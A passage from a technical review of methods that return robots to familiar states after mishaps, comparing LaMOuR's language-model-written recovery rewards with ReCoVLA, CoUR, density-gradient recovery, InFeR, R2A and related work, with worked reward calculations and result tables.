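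### How LaMOuR writes a recovery reward

*Text2Reward* needs somebody to state the task. After a mishap, working out what the robot should do is part of the problem, so LaMOuR has a language model do that as well. The model is GPT-4o, which accepts images as well as text. For the fallen chair, the procedure goes as follows:

1. A camera outside the robot takes one picture of the OOD state from a fixed viewpoint. It shows the two-armed robot and the chair lying on the floor.
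2. GPT-4o describes the picture in words, covering both the robot and the chair.
3. GPT-4o receives this description and the original task, which is to push the chair to a target. The prompt asks it to identify a valid state first and then work out how to get there. It concludes that the robot should set the chair upright.
4. GPT-4o receives this conclusion and a text description of the robot's state and actions. It writes a reward function, c_reward, and a test of validity, c_eval. Both use the distance from the arms to the chair and the chair's tilt.
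5. Soft actor-critic retrains a copy of the original policy on the new reward, starting each episode with the chair on the floor.

The test c_eval(s) returns 1 if the robot should be able to do its original task from state s, and 0 otherwise. It decides which reward the robot receives:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} r^{\text{task}}_t & \text{if } c_{\text{eval}}(s_t) = 1 \\ \lambda\, c_{\text{reward}}(s_{t+1}, a_t) & \text{if } c_{\text{eval}}(s_t) = 0\end{cases}$$

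The coefficient λ scales the recovery reward. The language model runs only before retraining begins, and the two functions are ordinary code, so evaluating them takes almost no time, whereas SeRO needs repeated passes through a network.

The same test controls policy consolidation:

$$L_{\text{LPC}} = c_{\text{eval}}(s_t)\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{org}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big)$$

While the chair is on the floor, this penalty is zero and doesn't restrict how the robot moves. Once the chair is upright, the full penalty applies and keeps the robot close to the way it originally pushed. SeRO and LaMOuR minimise the same objective, except that SeRO varies the penalty gradually with the uncertainty distance, while LaMOuR switches it on and off.

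The reward code for the chair works in stages. It first rewards the robot for bringing its arms close to the chair, then adds more as the chair tilts back up. Suppose the approach is worth 1 minus the distance in metres. Once an arm is within 0.1 metres, the robot also receives the fraction of the 90° tilt that it has undone. These formulas are invented, but they follow the same pattern as the generated code:

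| Situation | Staged reward | Reward for tilt alone |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 0.8 m away, chair on the floor | 0.2 | 0 |
| Arm 0.1 m away, chair on the floor | 0.9 | 0 |
| Arm 0.1 m away, chair halfway up | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The staged reward gives the robot credit for its first move towards the chair. It also doesn't penalize the robot for putting its arms in unfamiliar positions, which could raise the uncertainty distance in SeRO.

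### How well the retrained agents recover

On Ant, Hopper and Walker2D, LaMOuR returned agents to a valid state and restored their original performance with less retraining than SeRO. The two methods did about equally well on HalfCheetah. Kim and colleagues allowed 1 million steps of retraining for each robot.

LaMOuR also succeeded in the two tasks where SeRO had failed. The humanoid learned to push its upper body off the floor with its hands, bend one knee and stand up. The two-armed robot learned to grasp the spokes at the base of the chair, press down and rotate the chair until it stood upright.

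Starting from the fallen chair, the retrained robot got the chair to the target in 79.8% of attempts, compared with 82% for the original policy starting from valid states. If the retrained robot pushes an upright chair as well as the original did, it must be righting the chair in about 97% of attempts. The test used 100 episodes and five random seeds, and 79.8% fits 399 successes in 500 attempts. At that sample size, the gap of 2.2 percentage points could be due to chance.

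These results don't show how reliably a language model writes a good recovery reward. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, the setting that makes its answers most repeatable, and the five seeds probably shared the same reward code. If so, the differences between seeds reflect variation in the training but not in the code. GPT-4o might also write one good program per task but often write bad ones for other mishaps.

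*Text2Reward* served as a baseline on PushChair, using its published reward code for the original task. The agent failed to recover because that code doesn't account for a fallen chair. So a reward written by a language model has to be designed specifically for recovery.

This baseline would have been fairer if *Text2Reward* had been given the instruction to stand the chair up before pushing it. A person can write that instruction in a few seconds, and it would replace LaMOuR's first three steps. Automating this helps most when mishaps are varied or when nobody is watching the robot. There is also no comparison with a recovery reward written by an engineer. The *Text2Reward* results suggest that generated code might be competitive with one, but those tasks didn't involve recovery.

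The amount of practice required is a serious obstacle outside simulation. At 20 actions per second, 1 million steps take about 14 hours and the humanoid's 4 million take about 56, not counting the time to put the robot back on the floor between attempts. To teach a robot to get up, LaMOuR therefore needs either a simulator that can reproduce the fall or days of practice on the robot itself.

### What happens when a step is missing

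Kim and colleagues removed parts of the procedure on PushChair and examined the code that GPT-4o then wrote.

| Change | Resulting reward code |
|---|---|
| Write the code directly from the picture | Rewards righting the chair, but also moving it to the target |
| Write the code from the description of the picture | Same problem |
| Infer the recovery behaviour from the picture, with no separate description | About as good as the full procedure |
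| Leave out the worked example | Rewards only the chair's tilt |

Inferring the recovery behaviour before writing code appears to be the most important step. Without it, GPT-4o mixed the original task into the recovery reward. A robot trained on that code could collect reward by sliding the fallen chair across the floor to the target. SAC-env failed with the ant in much the same way.

The separate description of the picture seems unnecessary for the chair, since GPT-4o could work from the image directly. But the description may help an engineer check the procedure. If the model describes a fallen chair as upright, the error is much easier to spot in that sentence than in the code generated from it.

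Without the worked example, GPT-4o wrote the tilt-only reward. The example was for a different recovery behaviour, so it probably helped by showing what a staged reward looks like. The tilt-only reward matched the inferred behaviour, which was to reposition the chair, but it left out the approach because that behaviour didn't include how to reach the chair.

These comparisons are based on reading the code. Kim and colleagues explain why the faulty rewards should cause trouble, but they report no training runs with them. An agent might have learned to right the chair despite the extra term for moving it to the target, for instance if that term was small. The comparisons also cover only one task, so they don't show whether the humanoid needs the same steps.

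### What replaces the uncertainty estimate

SeRO needs almost no knowledge of the robot beyond what the policy network already contains. LaMOuR does without the uncertainty estimate but needs several other things, which are easier to supply in a simulator than on a working robot.

The picture must show what is wrong. A fallen chair is easy to see, but a jammed leg can look normal in a still image. A single picture also doesn't show speed, so it can't distinguish a robot that is toppling from one that is leaning. And the camera has to be outside the robot, which is easy to arrange in a simulator, but a delivery robot on a pavement may not have such a camera.

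The model also needs a text description of the state and action variables that specifies, for example, which of the ant's 105 numbers give the torso's orientation. An engineer can write this description once per robot and reuse it for different mishaps. This is less work than designing a reward for each mishap, but it requires variables with clear physical meanings. A policy that acts directly from camera images has no variable for the tilt of a chair, so the reward code would need another source for that measurement.

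Even variables with clear meanings may not be enough to calculate a good reward. PushChair's normal state includes the position of the chair's centre but not the distance to its nearest point, so Kim and colleagues added that distance for the reward code. In *Text2Reward*, Xie and colleagues had reported the same problem with an earlier method, which represented each object by one point and couldn't handle objects as complicated as an office chair.

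The policy never received these extra measurements and still learned to right the chair. This may not work in general, because a better reward can't teach an agent to respond to something it can't observe. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, by Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, used language models to design both the reward and the information given to the agent. Across five new tasks in grid worlds and robot control, improving only one of the two often failed, while improving both together consistently worked.

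For PushChair, someone also had to supply the worked example. Supplying one example takes little effort, but the tilt-only reward shows how much can depend on it.

Finally, LaMOuR depends on c_eval being correct, because c_eval controls both the reward and the consolidation penalty, as the uncertainty distance does in SeRO. If c_eval returns 1 while the chair is still on the floor, the robot gets the task reward there and the penalty pulls it towards its old pushing movements. If c_eval returns 0 when the chair is already upright, the robot keeps receiving the recovery reward and the penalty doesn't protect its original skill.

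The chair's test uses both its tilt and its distance from the robot's arms. If a state must pass on both, an upright chair that is out of reach counts as invalid, even though the original policy might be able to complete the whole task from there. This mistake would probably do little harm, since the recovery reward would just bring the arms closer, but treating an invalid state as valid is worse.

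Before retraining, an engineer can check c_eval by collecting states it accepts, running the original policy from each one and counting the successes. This takes a few hundred simulated episodes, far fewer than retraining. It also directly tests whether the original policy can succeed from those states, which an uncertainty estimate can't do.

### When it pays to stop short

LaMOuR's recovery reward is usually positive and highest just before the robot reaches a valid state, so the robot might collect more reward by staying there than by finishing its recovery. SeRO's reward avoids this problem because it is never positive.

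A reward of r at every step, continued forever, has a discounted total of

$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward of r at every step forever gives a discounted return of 100r. Suppose the humanoid's reward code returns 1 when the robot is kneeling. Scaled by λ = 0.05, that is 0.05 per step, so kneeling forever gives a return of 5. If running gives 1 per step, running forever gives a return of 100, so the robot can get a higher return by getting up and running.

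The margin shrinks as the recovery reward grows. The table shows the longest unrewarded delay the robot should accept before it starts to run, and the lowest chance of success that makes an immediate attempt worthwhile if failure leaves the robot with no further reward.

| Recovery reward per step, after scaling | Value of staying | Longest delay worth accepting | Lowest chance of success worth accepting |
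|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 298 steps | 5% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 68 steps | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | none | 100% |

When the recovery reward equals the task reward, the robot has no incentive to return. A robot that stays on its knees earns as much as one that runs, without any risk of falling. If the recovery reward is larger, even a robot that can stand up perfectly earns more by staying down.

LaMOuR's reward rule doesn't prevent this, because the language model sets the scale of the values its code returns. If the code returned 20 for kneeling instead of 1, the scaled reward would be 1 and the humanoid would be in the last row of the table. The agents recovered, so the problem evidently didn't arise in the six environments. For a new mishap, an engineer should find the largest value the reward code can return outside valid states, multiply it by λ and compare the result with the task reward.

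If λ is too small, errors in the learned value function can hide differences in the recovery reward. PushChair uses a λ of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.95, at which a constant reward adds up to 20 times its per-step value, compared with 100 times at a discount factor of 0.99. Both settings limit the reward the robot can collect by waiting next to a fallen chair.

Subtracting a constant so that the recovery reward is always negative would remove the incentive to wait, but it can create another problem if the robot can end the episode. PushChair originally gave a negative reward at every step to encourage speed. Kim and colleagues wanted episodes to end when the chair tipped over, but the agent could then avoid further negative rewards by tipping it. At −1 per step, tipping the chair after 5 steps gives a total reward of −5, while completing the task in 50 steps gives −50. Kim and colleagues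 made the reward positive and added a large penalty for tipping, which solved this problem but removed the incentive to finish quickly.

Another option is to reward the robot for the change in its score at each step instead of the score itself. The robot then gets no reward for kneeling still, however high the score for kneeling is.

### Selecting reward terms from a library

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCoVLA*, use rewards for progress and also give the language model much less freedom. Their system is for VLAs. A vision-language model watches a failed attempt and fills in a form with the type of failure, the stage of recovery, the objects involved, its confidence and the reward terms that apply. It selects these terms from a library of four, which measure how close two things are, whether the gripper holds an object, how near the object is to its destination and how far a lid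 has closed. Ordinary software then assembles the reward:

$$R = \sum_{k} m_k\, g_k(s_t)\big[\varphi_k(s_{t+1}) - \varphi_k(s_t)\big] - \Omega$$

Here φ_k is the score for term k, m_k is 1 if the vision-language model selected that term, and Ω penalises large or jerky corrections. The gate g_k is 1 only when the robot is ready for that stage. Suppose the robot has put a piece of broccoli in the wrong bowl, 0.4 metres from the correct dish. The gate for placing stays closed until the robot has grasped the broccoli. Carrying it to within 0.1 metres of the dish then raises the placing score from 0 to 0.75. The robot receives 0.75 in total for this, however long the move takes, and nothing for holding the broccoli still.

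The gates leave a possible loophole. The robot could grasp the broccoli for a reward of 1, carry it halfway for another 0.5, lose 1 by letting go, and then push it back without grasping it. The gate is closed during the push, so the lost progress isn't penalized, and each round adds about 0.5 to the reward before discounting and the penalty for large movements. A robot may never discover such an awkward trick, but it shows that rewarding progress can still leave an incentive to delay when parts of the reward switch on and off.

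ReCoVLA leaves the VLA's weights unchanged. For each type of failure, Hu and colleagues train a *residual policy*, a smaller network whose output is added to the VLA's action. Each residual policy trains for 300,000 steps in simulation, starting from scenes that reproduce the failure. On the physical robot, the vision-language model examines five images taken 15 seconds apart and activates the matching residual policy if it recognises a known failure. Switching the residual policy off restores the original policy exactly, so the original skill can't deteriorate, whereas LaMOuR's consolidation penalty only discourages changes to the policy.

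Hu and colleagues tested the design on three tasks: sorting vegetables, throwing away drink cans and packing a toolbox. The table gives average success over 20 attempts at each task.

| Version | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Correction trained on all reward terms for the task | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Only terms relevant to the failure, without gates | 48.3% | 40.0% |
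| Only relevant terms, with gates | 66.7% | 61.7% |

The comparison, which used trained agents, supports two of the conclusions that Kim and colleagues drew from reading code. Rewarding the whole task helped little, and rewarding the right stages in the right order helped a lot. With 60 attempts per version, the gain from the gates is only a little more than twice its standard error in each setting, so its size is uncertain, but its presence in both settings makes it more convincing.

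On the physical robot, Hu and colleagues also replaced some of the objects with ones of a different shape or appearance.

| Substitution | VLA alone | ReCoVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Pumpkin to tomato | 0% | 50% |
| Drink can to taller can | 30% | 70% |
| Cable to tape | 0% | 40% |
| Average | 10.0% | 53.3% |

The gain of 43.3 percentage points is much too large to be chance. It exceeds the 35-point gain with the usual objects because the VLA alone failed more often with the unfamiliar ones, which left more failures to rescue. If ReCoVLA spoils none of the attempts that the VLA would have completed alone, it rescues about 48% of the failures with both sets of objects. The researchers didn't test the ungated versions with the unfamiliar objects, so how much the gates contributed there is unknown.

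The physical results depend on the vision-language model choosing the right correction. It correctly identified 84.6% of 117 failures, and most of its mistakes confused similar failures, such as a can dropped on the table and one dropped on the ground. This figure covers only real failures, so it doesn't measure how often the model raises false alarms. The evaluation also allowed only answers that belong to the robot's current task, so the figure depends on knowing which task that is.

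The main drawback of ReCoVLA's restrictions is that every type of failure must be known and reproducible in simulation beforehand. If a new type occurs, the VLA continues without help. LaMOuR can write a reward for an unlisted failure, but it has to retrain before it can use that reward. A practical system might use stored corrections for common failures and generate a new reward offline when an unknown one keeps recurring. Hu and colleagues suggest expanding the list automatically as future work.

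The library also limits which recoveries the system can learn. Its four terms cover picking up, moving, placing and closing, which is enough for these three tasks. None measures whether an object is upright, so an engineer would have to add a term before the system could reward a robot for righting a chair.

### Uncertainty about the reward code

LaMOuR makes the reward independent of the policy network's uncertainty, but the language model can also be wrong. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tries to find the doubtful parts of a reward before training on it. The method, CoUR, splits the reward into terms, such as speed and stability, and has the language model write several versions of each term. It then calculates

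$$U(R_i) = 1 - \max\big(S_{\text{text}}(R_i),\, S_{\text{semantic}}(R_i)\big)$$

S_text measures how similar the versions are as strings of characters, and S_semantic compares their meaning using a network trained on code. If two versions use different variable names for the same calculation, S_text might be 0.4 and S_semantic 0.9, which gives an uncertainty of 0.1. CoUR prompts the language model to rewrite terms with high uncertainty. It then tunes each term's numbers separately with *Bayesian optimisation*, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings to try.

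This uncertainty is about the program, not the robot's state, and is not part of the reward. Recovery trained this way would still be uncertainty-free in the sense used here.

Like ensemble disagreement, the score has the weakness of measuring consistency rather than correctness. Without a worked example, GPT-4o rewarded only the chair's tilt. If it wrote that term ten times, U would be 0 and give CoUR no reason to change the term, even though nothing in the reward would guide the robot towards the chair. Comparing versions can show that the model writes a term in different ways, but not that a term is missing.

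Tuning the terms separately is also awkward when a recovery has stages. A robot that never reaches the chair can't correct the chair's tilt, so every setting of the tilt term looks equally useless until the approach term works. The engineer would have to tune the approach term first, or start some trials with the arms already at the chair.

Mo tested CoUR on nine simulated robots from IsaacGym and 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, none of them designed to test recovery. On the IsaacGym scale, a sparse reward scores 0 and a human-written one scores 1.

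| Method | IsaacGym score | Two-handed tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written reward | 1.00 | 45.9% |
| Eureka, which repeatedly revises reward code after training runs | 2.66 | 55.3% |
| Text2Reward | 2.78 | 56.9% |
| CoUR | 5.62 | 65.6% |

The results are promising, but the IsaacGym lead is hard to explain. Mo reports that tuning the terms separately improved IsaacGym scores by 12.4% on average. If that is a relative gain, CoUR would score about 5.0 without it, still far above Text2Reward. The uncertainty check reduced the training needed to reach a given performance by 20%, which improves speed rather than the final score. These two components therefore explain only a small part of the difference between 2.78 and 5.62. The reported scores average the best of ten checkpoints from each of five training runs, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates.

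For recovery, it may take less work to check the reward code by running it on a few states whose correct ranking is known. A chair on the floor should score lower than one halfway up, and an arm near the chair should score higher than one across the room. The second comparison would reveal the flaw in the tilt-only reward, which gives both arm positions the same score. This check still requires an engineer to know roughly how the recovery should go, which is what LaMOuR tries to get from the language model.

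## Returning to known states by density, stored paths or geometry

LaMOuR's humanoid trained for 4 million steps to learn to stand up. A robot can return much sooner if an engineer already knows what its actions do and where the familiar states are, because the robot can calculate a way back without practising in the new state. Most such methods were built for *imitation learning*, in which a policy copies demonstrations instead of maximising a reward.

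### Following the density of the training data

In *Back to the Manifold*, Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm to pick up a small plastic cylinder and drop it into a larger one. They used *behavioural cloning*, fitting a network to reproduce the action a human demonstrator took in each state. The state is an image from a fixed camera, and an action is a small movement of the gripper in three dimensions plus a command to open or close it.

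When someone pushes the gripper somewhere unfamiliar, the robot needs to know which movement leads back. The researchers therefore trained an encoder E that turns an image s into three coordinates, with the requirement that an action a shifts those coordinates by exactly a:

$$E(s') = E(s) + a$$

Here s′ is the image after the action. This property is called *equivariance*. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides over 1,741 recorded steps. In these steps, the arm moved around its workspace and handled the cylinder so that the encoder would learn to ignore the cylinder's position.

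If moving the gripper 5 cm to the left always shifts the coordinates by 5 cm to the left, the coordinates must equal the gripper's position plus a fixed offset. Most robot arms can calculate that position from their joint angles, so the encoder wasn't strictly necessary here. It would be more useful on a robot without reliable joint sensors.

A second network estimates the density ρ(z), which measures how common each position z is in the demonstrations. It is a weighted sum of bell curves:

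$$\rho(z) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_i,\sigma_i)$$

The network computes the centres μ_i, widths σ_i and weights w_i from the first image of the attempt and from whether the gripper is open or closed. The first image shows where the cylinder is. The current image would be a bad input because it shows the gripper, so the network could learn to put the density's peak wherever the gripper is. The gripper's state matters because hovering over the large cylinder is normal only when the robot is holding the small one.

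The recovery action follows the gradient of the density, the direction in which it rises fastest:

$$\pi_R(s) = \eta\,\nabla_z\,\rho(E(s))$$

Because a shift in z is also a movement of the gripper, the robot can carry out this action directly. It blends the recovery action with the original policy's action π(s), using a weight ρ̄ between 0 and 1 that rises with the density:

$$\tilde\pi(s) = \bar\rho\,\pi(s) + (1-\bar\rho)\,\pi_R(s)$$

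The direction comes from the training data and not from an estimate of the model's own uncertainty, so this is uncertainty-free recovery.

### One step in two dimensions

Suppose the density is a single round bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Measure distances in units of 10 cm and put the centre at (0, 0). Someone pushes the gripper to (1.2, 1.6), which is 2 units away. There

$$\rho = \frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-2^2/2} = 0.0215, \qquad \nabla\rho = -\rho\,(1.2,\,1.6) = (-0.026,\,-0.034)$$

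With η = 10, the recovery action is (−0.26, −0.34), or 2.6 cm along one axis and 3.4 cm along the other. It moves the gripper to (0.94, 1.26), where the density is 0.046, more than twice that at its previous position. Further steps bring it closer to the centre.

If the push had taken the gripper to (3, 4), half a metre from the centre, the same rule would move it only 0.003 millimetres, because the density there is so close to zero that it has almost no slope. The logarithm of the density still has a useful slope far from the centre. For this curve, its gradient is −z, so with η = 0.2 the gripper would move 4 cm starting from the first position and 10 cm starting from the second.

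Reichlin and colleagues write their formulas with the density itself, but their settings make more sense for its logarithm. They calculate the weight as

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\rho+2)/0.5}}$$

Because a density is never negative, this weight would always be at least 0.98, and the recovery action would never count for more than 2%. If the weight used log ρ instead of ρ, the recovery action would count for about 98% at (1.2, 1.6).

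### Tests on a physical arm

The researchers trained the policy and the density on 120 demonstrations and tested the robot with the cylinder in 20 positions. They then repeated the test under two harder conditions. In one, they trained the policy on data in which every action was offset by one step from its image, as if the camera lagged. In the other, they placed the cylinder where the original policy could normally do the task and pushed the gripper in a random direction at the start.

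| Condition | Policy alone: grasped | Policy alone: dropped in target | With recovery: grasped | With recovery: dropped in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 25% | 70% | 55% |
| Misaligned training data | 0% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| Gripper pushed away | 30% | 10% | 100% | 70% |

The last row is the most direct test of recovery, and the gain there is large. The gain under ordinary conditions is less certain, since the difference between 5 successes in 20 and 11 in 20 could be due to chance.

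With the misaligned data, the policy never succeeded alone but succeeded half the time when combined with the recovery rule, so the rule must have been doing part of the task itself. Demonstrators probably spent a lot of time near the cylinder, so climbing the density would also bring the gripper there. That is useful here, but it means the improvement reflects more than the robot's ability to return to familiar states.

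In a separate task, the robot had to push the cylinder across the table instead of lifting it. The encoder worked without retraining, but success rose only from 20% to 25%, which would be one extra success in 20 attempts.

### Why the method handles only translations

The encoder's equation treats every action as an addition to the coordinates, but addition can't represent rotations. If an action turns the gripper by 90°, four such turns produce the same camera image as at the start, so the encoder must give the same coordinates. Under the equation, however, the coordinates should have shifted by four times the action. In three dimensions, the order of rotations also matters, which addition can't capture. Reichlin and colleagues suggest replacing addition with the mathematics of rotation groups, but leave this for future work.

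A robot like the ant has a more basic problem because its actions are torques, and the effect of a torque depends on how fast the leg is already moving and whether the foot is touching the ground. Even if the gradient of a density correctly showed that the ant's torso should roll to the left, it wouldn't give the eight torques needed to roll it.

### Does a density avoid the problems of uncertainty?

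Estimating the density of known states avoids some of the problems with uncertainty estimates. A density estimate doesn't depend on several networks disagreeing, so it can't fail because they all make the same mistake. It also immediately gives the agent a direction back toward known states, whereas SeRO's agent has to discover by trial and error which actions reduce its uncertainty distance.

But a density still measures familiarity, so like SeRO's reward, it can lead a robot to a familiar state that isn't valid, or it can fall before it rises along a route back. SeRO's agent can still learn a route where its reward falls first, but gradient ascent with small steps never lowers the density, so it would leave a fallen humanoid on the floor or in another pose where the density has a local peak.

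Taking the logarithm prevents the slope from vanishing far from the data, but the slope there comes from the assumed shape of the bell curves, and no demonstration supports it. This is harmless for a gripper in open space, where a straight line back usually works. If a chair stands between the gripper and its familiar positions, the gripper will hit it by following that line.

Much of the method's success probably comes from working in three dimensions with known geometry. Estimating a density over images is harder. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) compared detectors for a navigating robot and found that a density estimator fitted to camera images recognised unfamiliar situations less well than scores taken from inside the policy.

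### Retracing the path or turning away

*InFeR* is a recovery system for robots that navigate by camera. Wang and colleagues retrain the navigation policy from scratch on its original data, with an added penalty that keeps its internal encoding of each image close to a standard normal distribution. An encoding far from that distribution triggers an alarm. Grad-CAM then traces the alarm back through the network to the parts of the image that caused it.

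The software divides the resulting heat map into left, centre and right, and follows fixed rules:

- If the unfamiliar part is on the right, the robot turns left.
- If it is on the left, the robot turns right.
- Otherwise, the robot backtracks by replaying its recent actions in reverse.
- If the alarm persists after a set number of attempts, the robot stops and asks for help.

The heat map only has to identify the correct third of the image, which is much less than a recovery reward requires.

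Wang and colleagues tested the system on Spot, a four-legged robot, with 20 trials for each type of failure. For comparison, they ran a version that ignored the heat map and chose its corrective actions at random.

| Failure | Correct response | With heat map | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black camera image | Ask for help | 100% | 100% |
| Dead end | Ask for help | 95% | 75% |
| Stuck among obstacles | Get out | 75% | 55% |
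| Moving obstacle suddenly close | Get out of the way | 85% | 55% |

The system handled 51 of 60 failures with the heat map and 37 of 60 without it, excluding the black images, which need no heat map. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But random movement already freed the robot in more than half of the recoverable cases, so many of these situations were fairly easy to escape. The robot sometimes stayed stuck among obstacles because a false spot on the heat map steered it back among them.

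Backtracking works because a robot that has walked a metre forward can walk a metre back. It restores the robot's earlier position but not the earlier state of its surroundings. *Rewind-IL* (2026), a system for robots that learn from demonstrations, has a related limitation when it sends the robot back to a stored intermediate state that it selected and checked in advance. If the robot was holding a cup in that state and has since dropped it, moving the arm back won't put the cup back in its grip.

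### When return can be guaranteed

None of these methods guarantees that the robot will get back. *Safe Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Robot Using Self Stabilization* (Sreenivas and Rao, 2021) defines a condition on a robot's states and actions under which it will always return to its safe training region by itself. The paper also proposes a strategy that returns the robot to this region in a finite number of steps after a disturbance, and reports much better performance than a standard reinforcement learning model.

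For example, suppose that from every disturbed state, some known action brings the robot at least 2 cm closer to the safe region. A robot 40 cm away then needs at most 20 steps to return. This guarantee requires the condition to hold in every state a disturbance could cause, including those nobody has tried. The overturned ant doesn't meet the condition if "closer" means less tilted, because it may have to swing its legs several times before its torso starts to turn. An engineer would need a measure of progress that also includes the momentum the ant builds up.

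### Moving the arm to a familiar starting pose

A robot arm that starts in an unusual pose can often move to a usual one. In *Retrieve to Act*, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) do this for VLAs. They train a diffusion model on the starting joint angles in the demonstrations. Training adds random noise to these angles, and the network learns to predict the noise. At deployment, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step until it has a plausible starting pose for the given instruction. The arm moves to that pose before the VLA takes its first action.

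The method, R2A, then keeps correcting the robot as it works. It searches a library of demonstrated movements, stored as joint angles and gripper states without images, for those that best match what the arm has just done. A small network sets how far to shift the VLA's planned movement towards the retrieved ones. When the robot replayed the retrieved movements without this blending, it succeeded in only 1.2% of attempts, compared with 89.0% for the full method.

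On *LIBERO-Plus*, R2A raised the success rate of the VLA GR00T N1.7 from 45.8% to 94.9% when the arm started in an altered pose. On the benchmark's longer tasks, R2A succeeded in 87.5% of such attempts, but only 49.9% without the initial correction. The VLA alone scored 60.0%, so the library search on its own seems not to have helped against a bad starting pose. The size of R2A's gain over the VLA on the longer tasks is less clear, since it is 27.5 percentage points by these figures but 56 in another analysis in the same paper.

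The correction helps more as the starting pose becomes more unusual. When the offset in joint angles grew from 0.1 to 0.5 radians, the VLA's success rate fell from 82% to 11%, while R2A's fell from 93% to 81%.

Results on a physical robot with two arms were more mixed.

| Task | Starting pose | VLA alone | R2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana in a pot and cover it | Usual | 60% | 80% |
| | Altered | 30% | 80% |
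| Put a cube in a drawer and close it | Usual | 55% | 85% |
| | Altered | 10% | 45% |

Since the objects stay where they are, the starting pose shouldn't matter if the arm is moved back perfectly. That seems to have been true for the banana task, but performance on the cube task still fell by 40 percentage points.

The diffusion model may also be more complicated than necessary. Pham and colleagues describe it as starting from random noise, so the familiar pose it generates isn't necessarily the nearest one. An engineer could instead store a single good starting pose and send the arm there. The ablation compares the model only with no correction, so it doesn't show whether this simpler method would work as well.

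R2A needs accurate joint angles and a clear path to the starting pose. Its library contains no scene geometry, so it can't detect a new obstacle on that path. Pham and colleagues also leave open how to handle physical failures that require a movement missing from the demonstrations. Other methods that reuse stored movements share this problem because, according to *RE4* (2026), they have no fallback when no demonstration is nearby.

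### Acting on predicted observations

Sometimes the robot is where it should be and an object isn't. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming the Unseen*, trained a policy together with a world model that predicts what the robot will observe next. Suppose the robot is about to pick up a block and somebody slides it 25 cm to the left, outside the area covered by the demonstrations. Recovery then goes as follows:

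1. The real observation differs from the predicted one by more than a threshold, which triggers an alarm.
2. The robot waits until the block is at rest. A separate program, a *pose estimator*, measures the block's new position, 25 cm to the left of where it should be.
3. The gripper moves 25 cm to the left.
4. The policy stops using the real observations and acts on predicted ones, in which the block never moved. Its actions are relative movements, so the same grasp works 25 cm further left.
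5. Once the gripper has closed on the block, it moves 25 cm back to the right. If real and predicted observations now agree, the policy returns to using the real ones.

The third step alone isn't enough. In ten simulated tasks with objects moved out of range, the full method succeeded in 73.8% of attempts. An ordinary policy that received the same position correction but kept using real observations succeeded in 23.9%. The unfamiliar view evidently still caused the ordinary policy to fail after the gripper had moved. In three tasks on a physical arm, the full method succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts, and the ordinary policy with the correction succeeded in one.

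In the simulated tests, the researchers fixed in advance when the disturbance and the recovery would happen, so they did not test the detector. The physical tests did use it, with a separate threshold for each task. The highest threshold, for pressing a button, was six times the lowest, for stacking blocks.

Predictions also become less reliable the longer the policy depends on them. When the policy used only predictions after the first observation, with no object displaced, its success rate in the ten simulated tasks fell from 93.0% to 61.4%. The method must therefore start in a familiar state and return to real observations fairly soon. It also needs a rule, such as the gripper closing, for deciding when each part of the task is complete.

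The tendency to predict familiar scenes was a fault in the simulated car's world model, but it is useful here because the pose estimator supplies the pose information that the prediction leaves out.

### The overturned ant and the fallen chair

These methods work well when the only problem is that a gripper, a walking robot or a block is in the wrong place. The two mishaps that recur in the earlier experiments are harder for them to handle.

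| Method | What it needs | Overturned ant | Fallen chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density gradient | Actions with known, additive effects and a clear path | Torques don't have additive effects | The arms return to familiar positions, but the chair stays down |
| InFeR | Recent actions that the robot can undo | Reversing the torques doesn't undo a fall | The arms retrace their path, but the chair stays down |
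| Self-stabilization | A condition that holds for every disturbed state | No guarantee unless someone proves the condition for inverted poses | The condition would have to cover the chair as well as the robot |
| R2A | Accurate joint angles and a clear path | The legs reach a standing posture in the air | The arms reach their starting pose, but the chair stays down |
| Predicted observations | The resting position of the displaced object | The displaced object is the robot itself | The robot can measure the chair's tilt but has no movement that undoes it |

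The last method comes closest to handling the chair on its side because it measures what is wrong. But its correction assumes that the same movements work in the new position. That is true after a block slides across a table, because gravity still acts on it in the same way. If the robot rotated its usual pushing movement by 90° to match the chair, however, it could push into the floor or lift upwards.

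InFeR is the only method with a built-in response when its other actions fail, which is to call for help. That would work for both mishaps if the alarm went off and somebody was nearby.

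## Learning corrections from a fixed dataset

In several offline reinforcement learning methods, the policy learns to steer back from slightly unfamiliar states. It learns this before anything goes wrong, using only recorded transitions, each with a state s, an action a, a reward and the next state s′. Because the correction is part of the policy, the robot doesn't need a detector to switch it on, an exit test to switch it off, or any practice after something goes wrong.

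### Untested actions and unvisited states

Most research on offline reinforcement learning addresses the different problem of untested actions. To update a value estimate, the agent needs the value of the action its current policy would take in s′. If the dataset contains no such action there, the network's estimate is a guess, and training favours guesses that are too high. Suppose ten untested actions are all worth 5 and each estimate is off by a random amount of up to 2. The highest estimate will be about 6.6 on average. An agent that could act would try the action with the highest estimate and discover the error, but offline the error feeds into later updates and can keep growing.

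A common remedy for unreliable value estimates is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data. In *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yan and Zhao (2025) argue that discouraging all such actions also rules out good ones, so they evaluate each one with a value function learned from the data. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) similarly sorts untested actions into beneficial and detrimental ones. UNIQ lowers value estimates where its networks disagree.

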